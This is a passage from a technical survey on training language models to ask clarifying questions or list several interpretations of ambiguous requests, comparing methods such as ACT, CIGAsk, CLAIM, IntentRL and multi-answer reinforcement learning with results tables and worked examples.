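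Shaikh and colleagues also examined Llama models trained on human feedback. They counted three ways speakers check that they understand each other: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". On average, these became 7.0% rarer after reinforcement learning with PPO and 12.1% rarer after DPO. The averages don't show how much of the drop came from clarifying questions. In their own DPO run on UltraFeedback, clarifying questions were no rarer afterwards (0.9% of turns, against 0.5% before), but agreement with human speakers about when to ask fell.

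People may judge a question differently once they see the answer it leads to. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) built a coding assistant that asks about vague requests before it writes code. In a small user study, people preferred its final answers to a baseline's in about 80% of cases. None of these studies had the same people judge a question both on its own and with the conversation that followed, so the size of any human bias against questions remains unknown.

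### Scoring a question by the conversation that follows

Zhang and colleagues scored clarifying questions at the end of the exchange. For each ambiguous question in their training data, they generated six clarifying questions and one direct answer, and created a simulated user for every recorded answer. Each simulated user replied to each clarifying question, and the model then answered. A clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. They scored the direct answer the same way and preferred it in a tie, so that the model would not learn to ask unnecessary questions.

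The film request would have two users, one for each reading. The both-genres query satisfies one of them and scores 0.5. The question "Does the budget apply to both genres?" scores 1 if the model then writes the right query for each user. A question about the films' release dates wouldn't reveal which query each user wants, so it would score at most 0.5 and lose the tie to the both-genres query. DPO training on pairs of these responses then raises the probability of the higher-scoring response in each pair.

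The table shows AmbigQA results for three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The scores measure the overlap between the model's answers and the recorded ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuned on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
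| Always asks, questions ranked by outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Decides whether to ask, ranked by outcome | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking clarifying questions by outcome beat ranking them with an ordinary reward model by 4 to 6 points. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model also had to decide whether to ask. The Llama 2 version asked for clarification on about 56% of users' questions, and its decisions matched the human labels for ambiguity 53.7% of the time. Asking at random at the same rate matched the labels 52.1% of the time.

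The scores for asking are probably too high. On questions with only one answer, outcome-trained Llama 3 scored 42.9, compared with 31.2 for answering directly. These questions needed no clarification, so the user's reply must have helped in some other way, unless the separate model that answered after the reply was better. The simulated users knew the answer they were looking for. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained it, but a reply can still hint at it, and a real user who doesn't know the answer can't give such hints.

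### Contrasting whole dialogues

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts from recorded conversations in which each assistant turn is labelled as a question or an answer. Its method, ACT (action-based contrastive self-training), first pairs each recorded turn with a reply of the other type. If the assistant asked which year the user meant, for example, a larger model writes a reply that answers straight away, and that reply becomes the rejected response.

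During training, the model also writes its own reply to each turn. If it answers when it should have asked a question, or the reverse, its reply replaces the rejected response. If it takes the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. If that answer is good enough, the whole exchange becomes the preferred response; otherwise, it becomes the rejected one. The model is then updated with DPO.

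Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using 50 conversations from PACIFIC, a dataset of questions about financial reports. The first column of scores measures how well the model chose between asking and answering, with both actions counting equally. The second measures the quality of its answers after it asked.

| Training | Choice of action | Answers after asking |
|---|---|---|
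| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| Fixed pairs only | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| Pairs with the model's own replies | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT, with conversations played out | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Playing out the conversations had little effect on when the model asked questions, but it either made the questions more useful or made the model better at using the replies.

The test closest to the film request is AmbigSQL, which Chen and colleagues created by making clear database requests ambiguous. With 50 training conversations, 43.6% of final queries returned the right result with ACT, compared with 21.9% with supervised fine-tuning. With 250 conversations, the figures were 52.3% and 51.0%, and supervised fine-tuning on all 14,000 reached 63.1%. ACT's advantage here was that it needed little data. Both methods chose the right action over 99% of the time with 250 conversations, so the artificial ambiguities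 were probably easy to spot.

Accuracy can be misleading when ambiguous turns are rare, as they are in a third dataset, Abg-CoQA. An ordinary form of DPO trained on 250 conversations chose the right action 88.0% of the time, compared with 86.2% for ACT. But its balanced score was 46.8, which at that accuracy means the model almost never asked when it should have. ACT's balanced score was not much better, at 53.3.

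### Setting the price of a question

These methods teach one fixed willingness to ask, although a driver using voice control and a programmer at a desk may want different behaviour. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the costs into the prompt and trained the model to maximise

$$\text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions asked} - \beta \times \text{words in the final answer}$$

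with accuracy measured from 0 to 100. A question pays when it raises the expected accuracy by more than α. Answering several readings at once pays when the extra words cost less than the accuracy they add.

In the film example, a guess is right 60% of the time, so asking a question can add 40 points. This outweighs the penalty for asking at α = 20, so asking is better than guessing. If listing the second query takes 15 more words, the length penalty at β = 0.7 is 10.5 points, which is smaller than the penalty for asking. At β = 5 the length penalty is 75 points, and the model should ask instead.

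Training on whichever conversation earned the highest reward would favor guessing, because a lucky guess earns the full reward with no penalty. Berant and colleagues therefore averaged the reward for each course of action over all the readings of a request. They then trained the model on the best examples of the course with the highest average. They repeated this for nine combinations of penalties.

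The resulting model, based on Gemma 2 9B, asked for clarification on about 55% of AmbigQA questions when there was no penalty for asking, 43% at a penalty of 2 and 18% at a penalty of 20. It also behaved sensibly at penalties it had not seen in training. Prompting alone was less reliable. As the stated penalty rose, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, from 34% to 22%, but it listed several answers so often that its overall reward on ambiguous questions was even lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

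A model can ask questions at the right overall rate and still make many wrong decisions about when to ask. Raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 20 changed the best action for some requests. The trained model changed its action correctly for 45% of those requests on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC.

Asking also helps little if the model doesn't have the information to answer the clarified question. Forcing the untrained Gemma model to ask before answering raised its accuracy on ambiguous AmbigQA questions by only 2 points, from 14.3 to 16.3. On PACIFIC, where the prompt contains the relevant table, the gain was 10 points. Berant and colleagues assume that someone supplies the costs the method needs, and suggest inferring them from users' feedback in future.

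### CIGAsk: separate rewards for what to ask and when

A reward at the end of a conversation is the same whether the model asked a good question or asked a bad one and then guessed correctly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) addresses this with CIGAsk, which adds two rewards to GRPO. The model can ask up to three questions before it answers. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the intended reading. The final answer is scored by its overlap with the stored answer.

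The first added reward, counterfactual information gain, scores each question by what the user's reply contributes. A frozen reference model estimates the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{with reply}) - \log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{without reply})$$

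Suppose the user wants the budget to apply only to thrillers, and the reference model initially gives that query a probability of 0.2. The model asks whether the budget covers both genres, the user replies that it doesn't, and the probability rises to 0.9. The gain is log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5. If the model asks "Could you be more specific?" and the user replies "What do you need to know?", the probability stays at 0.2 and the gain is zero. Training compares the gains of questions asked for the same prompt and applies the result only to the words of the question. A useful question can therefore receive some credit even if the final answer is wrong.

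The gain has no effect when the model never asks, so a second reward teaches it when to do so. It depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous:

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The bonus favours asking even for some requests that are probably clear. If the model assigns probability $q$ to a request being ambiguous, asking earns $0.6q - 0.3$ on average and not asking earns $-0.3q$, so asking earns more once $q$ exceeds one third. If not asking on a clear request also earned +0.3, the threshold would be one half. GRPO's rescaling within each group of samples pushes the actual threshold back towards one half, because it shrinks large reward gaps more than small ones.

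#### Results

The main test used 1,952 questions from PACIFIC. All the rows below use Qwen2.5-7B. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the final answer overlaps with the stored one.

| Method | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to ask first every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
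| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, final answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| With information gain added | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| With the bonus added | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk, with both | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

After supervised fine-tuning on about 1,300 conversations that contained clarifying questions, the model still never asked one. Scoring the end of the conversation barely helped, because reinforcement learning can reward only the questions that the model happens to ask. The bonus was the main reason the model began asking. Without the bonus, about twice as many of the questions failed, usually because the model answered its own question or restated the request. Information gain mainly improved what happened after the question, raising the score on those conversations from 0.700 to 0.768.

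The reference model has to stay frozen. When Li and colleagues used the model in training to score its own questions, the overall score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests.

CIGAsk still asks too much in this test. Only about 16% of PACIFIC questions are ambiguous, and CIGAsk asks for clarification on 26% of the clear ones, so roughly three in five of its clarifying questions are unnecessary. The same method did better when used to train Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones. All the results come from single training runs, so part of this difference could be due to chance.

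CIGAsk and earlier methods are closer in performance than the reported scores suggest. On Gemma 2 9B, CIGAsk scored 0.774 and the steerable model of Berant and colleagues scored 0.726. But the steerable model's score gives equal weight to ambiguous and clear questions, and it did much better on clear ones. Weighting ambiguous questions at 16% and clear ones at 84%, as in CIGAsk's data, raises its score to 0.773. The rates of asking aren't comparable either, because the steerable model's rate includes settings in which training penalized questions heavily. When CIGAsk and ACT used the same base model, CIGAsk scored 0.709 and ACT scored 0.681, again under different test conditions.

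Li and colleagues also tested whether the PACIFIC-trained model would ask too many clarifying questions on other data. It asked for clarification on 9.4% of questions from NQ Open, a set of real search queries, which they take as a sign of restraint. But AmbigQA draws its questions from NQ Open, and its annotators found more than half of them ambiguous. Even if some of those labels are wrong, a model that asks this rarely is probably still picking one reading of many ambiguous questions without checking with the user.

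### Using disagreement instead of labels

CIGAsk needs a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every training example. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, do without either by treating disagreement among language models as a sign that a request is unclear. Five models answer the same request, and an algorithm groups answers with similar meanings. If a share $p_i$ of the answers falls into group $i$, the uncertainty is the entropy

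$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A request counts as unclear when $E$ reaches 0.45. With natural logarithms, five identical answers give 0 and a four-to-one split gives 0.50, so one different answer is enough. A separate model judges whether the request lacks essential information, and a third model makes the decision if the two signals conflict.

For each unclear request, one of the five models also writes three possible questions and simulates the user's replies. The five models then answer again with each reply, and the pipeline keeps the question that reduces their disagreement most. About 10,000 examples made this way are used to train a single 8-billion-parameter model, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. Once trained, this model doesn't consult the other five. The training data therefore reflects the five models' uncertainty, which may not match what the trained model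 knows.

On CLAMBER, a general test of clarification, the trained model judged correctly whether a question was needed 65.2% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the untrained Qwen3-8B and 64.2% for ClariLM, an earlier method that used around 120,000 training examples. On another test, choosing questions by how much they reduced disagreement raised the share that addressed the right missing detail from 43.1% to 55.2%. In comparisons by experts and ordinary users, CLAIM won more often than it lost against most baselines, though its lead was smaller against larger models. These tests measure the decision to ask and the question itself, but not whether the user eventually got the right answer.

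CLAIM and CIGAsk both reward a question for what changes after the reply. CIGAsk measures movement towards the correct answer, while CLAIM measures movement towards agreement among five models, which can increase even if they all agree on something wrong. If all five models read the film budget as covering both genres, the entropy is zero, and only the judge that looks at the wording could still flag the request. CLAIM saves a great deal of annotation, but it can pass on any default reading that the five models share.

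### Where trained asking goes wrong

#### Too many questions, or vague ones

The easiest way to make a model ask questions is to tell it to, but this mostly changes how often it asks. Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to check its understanding in emotional support conversations. Follow-up questions rose from 11% of its turns to 42%, compared with 28% for human supporters. Clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.2%, but they coincided with those of human supporters slightly less often than expected by chance.

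A well-timed question can also be too vague to help. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asked for an operating loss carryforward, which the table listed for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

The simulated user probably makes vague questions look less effective than they are, because it was instructed to push back against them and not to volunteer information. A real person asked for more context might well answer "the 2019 figure". Training with such a strict user does, however, encourage precise questions.

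#### Users who always know what they meant

Simulated users also know exactly which reading they intend. Real users may not have considered the difference, may not understand the question or may leave. In the opening calculation, suppose that a share $r$ of users gives a useful reply and that the model otherwise has to guess, with its original probability $p$ of being right. Asking then pays when

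$$c < r\,(1-p)$$

If a correct answer scores 1 and the model's best guess at the intended reading is right with probability $p$ = 0.6, asking is worthwhile when the penalty for it is below 0.4, provided every user gives a useful reply. If only 80% do and the model falls back on its best guess for the rest, the limit drops to 0.32. If the other 20% abandon the conversation, it drops to 0.2. A model trained only on users who always reply will therefore ask too often when some users don't reply.

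Faulty replies can also damage training. When a 3-billion-parameter model simulated the user for CIGAsk, the final score fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and the trained model asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%. In a check of eight cases, this simulator's reply fitted the intended meaning only once, while a 7-billion-parameter simulator's reply fitted every time. Training with the larger simulator worked almost as well as training with GPT-4o. Li and colleagues have not tested the method with human replies.

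#### Ambiguity that depends on the model

ACT and CIGAsk treat ambiguity as a property of the request and record it in a label. Chen and colleagues concede that the labels may not be objective. Even a perfect label may not show whether a particular model should ask. Tang and colleagues point out that a model with information about only the 2016 *Jungle Book* film can't answer if the user replies that they meant the 1967 one. They propose that a model should ask if it can answer at least two of the readings, answer directly if it can answer only one, and decline if it can answer none.

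Tang and colleagues estimate which readings a model can answer by having it list possible answers and write a reworded question for each. The model then answers each reworded question several times, and an answer counts only if the model reliably repeats it. They also tested existing ambiguity detectors against labels based on these estimates, which depend on the model. Most detectors did little better than chance, although earlier work had found them good at predicting whether the request itself was ambiguous.

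Scoring by outcome automatically takes into account what the model knows. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, a question that doesn't lead the model to a better answer ties with answering directly, and ties go to the direct answer. They compared this method with a separate detector trained to decide when to ask, which matched human ambiguity labels more often (59.0% versus 53.7%) but led to slightly worse final answers (23.9 versus 24.3). Unlike outcome scoring, CIGAsk's bonus penalises a model for not asking about a request labelled ambiguous, even if the reply wouldn't help the model.

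The proposed rule can mislead users. If a model knows only the 2016 film and answers "Scarlett Johansson", someone who meant the 1967 film gets a wrong answer with no warning. Adding "in the 2016 film" would have exposed the mistake, though asking a clarifying question wouldn't have produced the right answer. The rule also leaves out readings that a model recognises but can't answer, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. In those cases, the model could say what it doesn't know.

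#### People often leave ambiguity alone

People ask about ambiguous wording less than one might expect, which limits human conversation as a source of training examples. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which one player, the architect, told another, the builder, how to build a structure in Minecraft. The builders asked 182 clarifying questions. Only one ambiguous reference to something said earlier occurred near the subject of such a question. Builders asked mostly about the task, for example whether a pattern would repeat.

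Much of the ambiguity was harmless. When an architect says "that's perfect", nobody needs to know what "that" refers to. In other cases the builder guessed and corrected the mistake afterwards. When one architect referred to "the previous one", the builder chose the wrong block, heard that it was wrong, fixed it and asked "like that?". Given the same conversation, a language model asked which of two positions the architect meant. The models that Madge and colleagues tested generally asked more often than people about unclear references and less often about the task.

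Guessing works well for these builders because the architect watches every move and a misplaced block takes seconds to remove. A model trained on such conversations would learn to guess even when no one is watching and mistakes are harder to undo.

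## Training models to answer several readings at once

A model can answer every reading of an instruction in the same response. If the user can tell the answers apart, they don't have to reply to a clarifying question first, and there is no risk that the model silently picks the wrong reading. Models rarely do this well when only prompted to, so researchers have changed the reward. It is still a single number, but it now depends on the whole set of answers in a response.

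### IntentRL: recall for ambiguous requests, precision for clear ones

Saparina and Lapata developed a training method called IntentRL for requests like the film one. The model first reasons about how the request could be understood, then writes up to five pairs, each with an explicit interpretation and the answer that follows from it. A clear request should get only one pair. The model can see the earlier pairs as it writes each new one, which should discourage repetition. Saparina and Lapata describe the result as a form of Overton pluralism, in which one response presents a range of views.

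Training requires only a list of accepted answers for each request, not written interpretations or clarifying questions. Each answer from the model gets a similarity score against each accepted answer. For SQL, the score is 1 if the two queries return the same result and 0 otherwise. For answers in words, the score measures how many words they share. An algorithm then pairs the model's answers with the accepted ones to maximize the total similarity $S$. Each answer can belong to only one pair, so writing the same query twice does not increase $S$.

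If the model gives $|P|$ answers and the dataset accepts $|A|$, the reward is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{S}{|A|} \;\text{ for ambiguous requests}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{S}{|P|} \;\text{ for clear ones.}$$

The film request is ambiguous, so the model's answer is scored by recall. An unambiguous version would be "Show horror films and thrillers, each with a 20M budget", for which the only correct query applies the budget to both genres.

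| Response | Reward for the ambiguous request | Reward for the clear request |
|---|---|---|
| Both-genres query only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both queries | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both queries and a faulty one | 1 | 0.33 |

During training, the dataset's label determines which reward applies, but the model doesn't see the label. Let $q$ be the probability that a request is ambiguous, given the information available to the model. Listing both queries earns an average reward of $q + 0.5(1-q)$, and giving one earns $0.5q + (1-q)$, so listing both is better when $q$ is above one half. The threshold is the same for any number of readings $n$, because listing all of them instead of giving one gains $1 - 1/n$ on an ambiguous request and loses the same amount on a clear one.

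This calculation assumes that the model answers correctly. If it gets the additional query right only half the time, listing both gains 0.25 on an ambiguous request but still loses 0.5 on a clear one, so the threshold rises to two thirds. Uncertainty about which query a clear request calls for lowers the threshold. A model that would choose the right one 80% of the time should list both once $q$ exceeds 0.375.

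#### How the mix of training data moves the threshold

Clear requests outnumber ambiguous ones in the original training data. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous examples until there were three for every clear one. This makes a model more likely to list several readings when it can't confidently classify a request, because such requests are now more likely to be ambiguous in the training data.

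The size of the shift depends on the original mix. The *AMBROSIA* training set has 1,026 ambiguous requests and 2,380 clear ones, so the new ratio multiplies the odds of ambiguity by about seven. Listing becomes worthwhile for a type of request that was ambiguous 13% of the time in the original data, because it is ambiguous half the time in the new data. Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, has 741 ambiguous examples and 5,727 clear ones, so the odds rise 23-fold and listing becomes worthwhile at about 4%.

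Without the rebalancing, IntentRL almost stopped listing multiple answers. Full coverage, the share of ambiguous requests for which a response contains every accepted answer, was 9.2% instead of 74.1% on *AMBROSIA* and 15.5% instead of 61.0% on Abg-CoQA. Precision on clear questions in Abg-CoQA was 82.1% instead of 40.7%. When Saparina and Lapata reached the same ratio of clear to ambiguous examples on Abg-CoQA by discarding clear ones, full coverage was 59.4%, so the ratio mattered more than the amount of data. They suggest that clear examples are easier and steadily reinforce single answers when they dominate. A model that could reliably recognise ambiguity would have been much less sensitive to the ratio.

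### What IntentRL achieved

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B, a small model, with DAPO, the variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning of the same model and with larger models that had instructions to list interpretations. These are the *AMBROSIA* results, in percent:

| Method and model | Full coverage, ambiguous | Recall, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Precision, clear |
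|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen3 4B | 3.8 | 22.5 | 30.8 | 18.8 |
| Prompted Qwen3 235B | 18.3 | 46.2 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| Prompted GPT-5.4, high effort | 16.0 | 50.3 | 45.7 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3 4B | 58.8 | 68.5 | 75.6 | 74.7 |
| IntentRL, Qwen3 4B | 74.1 | 82.4 | 77.5 | 74.7 |

The test contains only 131 ambiguous requests, so IntentRL's lead over supervised fine-tuning amounts to about 20 requests. Saparina and Lapata also tried Gemma and Llama models, and IntentRL again beat fine-tuning, by 19 points of full coverage with Gemma and 7 with Llama.

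Part of the improvement came from better SQL. With a plain prompt, the untrained model answered 56.3% of clear requests correctly, and after IntentRL it answered 88.7% correctly. Ambiguous requests in this test have 2.3 accepted queries on average. If a model found every reading and wrote each query correctly at those rates, independently of the others, it would fully cover about 27% of ambiguous requests before training and 76% after. The untrained model fully covered only 3.8%, so it was missing readings as well as writing incorrect queries. The trained model fully covered 74.1%, close to the estimate.

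IntentRL's advantage over supervised fine-tuning was much larger on AmbiQT, a set of ambiguous requests about more complex, real-world databases. Neither model had trained on it. IntentRL reached 49.1% full coverage, while the fine-tuned model reached 9.1%, about the same as the untrained model's 9.3%. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned the typical layouts and queries of *AMBROSIA* more than a general way of finding readings. AmbiQT mainly tests requests in which a word could refer to several columns or tables. It doesn't test attachment ambiguities like the one in the film request, so it's unknown how well the ability to handle those transfers to new databases.

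On Abg-CoQA, IntentRL fully covered 61.0% of ambiguous questions, compared with 45.5% for the prompted model and 20.3% for the fine-tuned one. But its precision on clear questions was only 40.7%, compared with 70.6% for the fine-tuned model. Since 90.9% of its responses to these questions contained the right answer, it typically gave at least two answers to a question that had one. This excess is expected given the 4% threshold. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, it is better to give additional plausible interpretations than to commit silently to a wrong one. In their test set, however, clear questions outnumber ambiguous ones by more than seven to one, so most of the unneeded answers would go to people whose question was clear.

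#### Comparison with asking

IntentRL also scored higher on Abg-CoQA than ACT, the method from the previous section that trains a model to choose between asking and answering. The similarity between final and accepted answers was 83.0 for IntentRL and 75.1 for ACT. IntentRL used Qwen3 4B as its base model and ACT used the older Zephyr 7B, so we can't conclude from the gap that listing works better than asking.

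Saparina and Lapata also had the IntentRL model list its interpretations privately and then ask one open question. A larger model simulated different users' replies, and the IntentRL model answered each one. Full coverage on *AMBROSIA* was 63.4%, compared with 74.1% when the model listed its interpretations directly. Some questions didn't address the ambiguity, and the simulated users left out some possible replies. The model had no training in asking questions, so a method like ACT might close this gap. The private interpretations did help, since the untrained model reached only 8.4% when it asked without them.

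### When the right answers come with unhelpful labels

Saparina and Lapata print the trained model's response to the full wording of the film request in *AMBROSIA*. The model wrote five pairs. Two of the queries apply the budget only to thrillers, and two apply it to both genres. The remaining query returns nothing because it looks for a single database row whose genre is both horror and thriller, which can never exist.

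The response includes both readings, so it can earn full recall. A user would still struggle to choose between them because the labels hardly differ. One query that applies the budget only to thrillers is labeled "horror films and thriller films that have a budget of 20 million", which repeats the original ambiguity. A program could remove duplicate queries by comparing their results, but the remaining labels would still be vague.

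A human study of IntentRL's labels would not necessarily catch this failure, because a label that repeats the ambiguity is compatible with either query. Annotators judged only whether each label was compatible with its answer, and for *AMBROSIA* they said yes 91.7% of the time. Saparina and Lapata acknowledge that some labels only paraphrase the request. The reward does not favor more specific labels, because it scores only the answers. Training the model to give answers without labels worked almost as well, with 71.8% full coverage. A reward could also test the labels, for instance by giving each one to a separate model and checking whether that model writes the matching query.

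Dutta and colleagues make the related criticism that coverage shows little about how efficiently the user reaches the intended answer. A response with five pairs can have the same coverage as one with two.

Recall also does nothing to discourage padding on ambiguous requests. *A²Search* trains on questions with several accepted answers and uses the F1 score, which combines recall and precision:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matched answers}}{\text{answers given} + \text{answers accepted}}$$

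For the film request, giving one correct query scores 2/3 and giving both scores 1. Giving five queries that include both correct ones scores 4/7, which is worse than giving one correct query. The same formula works for clear requests, so training doesn't need labels marking which requests are ambiguous. *A²Search* reports an average F1 of 48.4 on four sets of multi-step questions for a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way. A model trained on the same questions with only one accepted answer each scored 44.4. The multi-answer model gave an average of 1.51 answers per question across the tests, so it had not learned to add many extra answers.

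### Why repeated sampling is not enough

A developer might hope to find the readings without special training, by running the same request several times and pooling the answers. Saparina and Lapata tested this in an appendix with the untrained Qwen3 4B and a plain prompt that didn't mention ambiguity. On *AMBROSIA*, the results were:

| Answers pooled | Recall, ambiguous | Full coverage, ambiguous | Recall, clear |
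|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 0% | 56.3% |
| 5 | 24.2% | 0% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 24.2% | 0% | 66.7% |

Pooling ten samples raised recall on clear requests by 10 points, so the samples did vary. But they never included a correct query for every reading of an ambiguous request. On Abg-CoQA, ten samples raised full coverage from 10.6% to 18.7%. Prompting the model to consider several answers gave 35.8% with a single response.

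Saparina and Lapata conclude that ambiguity isn't inherently captured in the model's output distribution, but that conclusion is too strong given their sampling settings. They used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p of 0.8, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 80% and discards the rest. Suppose the two film queries diverge at a single token, the opening bracket. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, the thrillers-only query could have a probability of up to 27% at that point and still never appear. The test shows that readings disappear under ordinary settings, which matters to users, but some of them may still have substantial probability in the model.

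Sampling has worked better under other conditions. For each question, *A²Search* collected 16 answers from each of five models that could search Wikipedia. Four other models checked whether the evidence supported each new answer, which needed at least three votes to be kept. This produced alternative answers for 19.0% of 49,938 questions, and for 27.6% of those from MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. The 80 attempts per question came from different models that found different documents, so the answers had more sources of variation than in Saparina and Lapata's test. As in AmbigQA, some alternatives differ only in detail, such as Constantinople and a palace in Constantinople as the place where a man died.

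### Multi-answer reinforcement learning

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to give a fixed number $K$ of different answers in one response. In most of their experiments $K$ is three. The reward counts how many of the answers $a_i$ belong to the accepted set $\mathcal{Y}^*$:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in \mathcal{Y}^*]$$

The reward drops to zero if any answers are the same, because three copies of one correct answer would otherwise earn 3. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), which mainly concerns scoring sets with several numbers, removes duplicates for the same reason when it trains with this sum. Unlike IntentRL, the method doesn't teach the model when to give several answers. With $K$ = 3, a model would have to add a third query to the two correct ones for the film request, and it would also give three answers to a clear request.

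When only one answer is acceptable, the reward is 1 if that answer appears anywhere in the model's set of answers, so an uncertain model can earn more by giving several answers than by giving only its best guess. If one answer is right with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, a model that gives both always earns the reward, while the best single guess earns it 60% of the time.

#### Adding a confidence to each answer

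In another version, the model also states a confidence $q_i$ between 0 and 1 for each answer. The reward then subtracts the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidences and the outcomes:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(q_i - \mathbf{1}[a_i \in \mathcal{Y}^*]\right)^2$$

If an answer is right with probability $p$, the expected squared difference between the model's stated probability $q$ and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. For a given answer, the last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the model does best by stating $q = p$.

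*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the source of the single-answer version of this reward, raises the worry that a model could achieve perfect calibration by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. The reward doesn't favor this strategy. If the model gives one answer with probability $p$ of being correct and states its confidence honestly, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so a likelier answer always has a higher expected reward.

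#### Results on diagnosis, incomplete questions and code

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks. In DDXPlus, the model is given a patient's symptoms, and several plausible diagnoses count as correct. In HotPotQA-Modified, each question has one right answer, but one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it are missing. MBPP consists of short programming problems with many correct solutions. The table compares three ways of getting three answers when the model doesn't state its confidence in them. For separate samples, the first-answer column gives the accuracy of one sample chosen at random.

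| Task | Method | Correct answers per set | First answer correct | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Single-answer training, three samples | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis | Single-answer training, prompted for three | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| Diagnosis | Multi-answer training | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| Incomplete questions | Single-answer training, three samples | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
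| Incomplete questions | Single-answer training, prompted for three | 0.23 | 17% | 551 |
| Incomplete questions | Multi-answer training | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| Code | Single-answer training, three samples | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| Code | Single-answer training, prompted for three | 0.95 | 35% | 695 |
| Code | Multi-answer training | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

The paper defines the first measure as a share of the three answers, but the values for code go above 1, so they look like counts. If they are counts for diagnosis too, even the best method got fewer than one in three diagnoses right. The 0.17 for incomplete questions is also odd, because a set of samples must contain the right answer at least as often as a randomly chosen sample from it is right. The fairer comparison there is between 0.23 and 0.27.

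On diagnosis, the accuracy of the top answer fell from 0.50 to 0.42. The drop seems to come from having to produce several answers and may not be due to multi-answer training, because the single-answer model also fell to 0.42 when the prompt asked it for three diagnoses. The reward doesn't correct this because it ignores the order of the answers. Someone who reads only the first diagnosis is worse off, even though the full set contains more correct ones.

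Accuracy on code rose instead, from 0.29 to 0.49, but the baseline is weak. The untrained model already got 34% of its first programs right when prompted for three, so single-answer training had apparently achieved little. The additional variety can also be superficial. In one example from Puri and colleagues, two of the model's three programs compare the lengths of two numbers written as text, and differ only in whether they store the text first.

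The clearest benefit is efficiency, because a set of answers needs only one chain of thought, while separate samples repeat much of the same reasoning. On diagnosis, a set took 57% as many tokens as three samples. In 30 answers per patient, the multi-answer model gave about eight different diagnoses and the single-answer model about four.

### Several right answers, or several guesses at one

A list of answers can mean that all of them are right or that at most one is. Puri and colleagues illustrate both cases with a patient who has a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. The doctor doesn't yet know the cause, and appendicitis and a kidney stone are competing guesses about it. The doctor might order a blood count and a urine test, and both would be appropriate.

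Both film queries are correct, each for its own reading of the instruction. If a model's confidence measures whether a query is a legitimate answer, it should be 1 for both. If it measures whether this user wants that query, and 60% of users want the budget condition to apply to both genres, the right confidences are 0.6 and 0.4. A Brier reward can train a model to give either pair of numbers, depending on whether the training data accepts both queries or only the one that a particular user meant.

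The difference between readings and rival guesses also affects what the user should do with the list. Users can choose between readings because they know what they meant. A patient can't choose between appendicitis and a kidney stone that way, and a model that labelled them "interpretations" would encourage the patient to try. The model should give probabilities and a way to find out more when it lists rival guesses, and label readings by how they differ.

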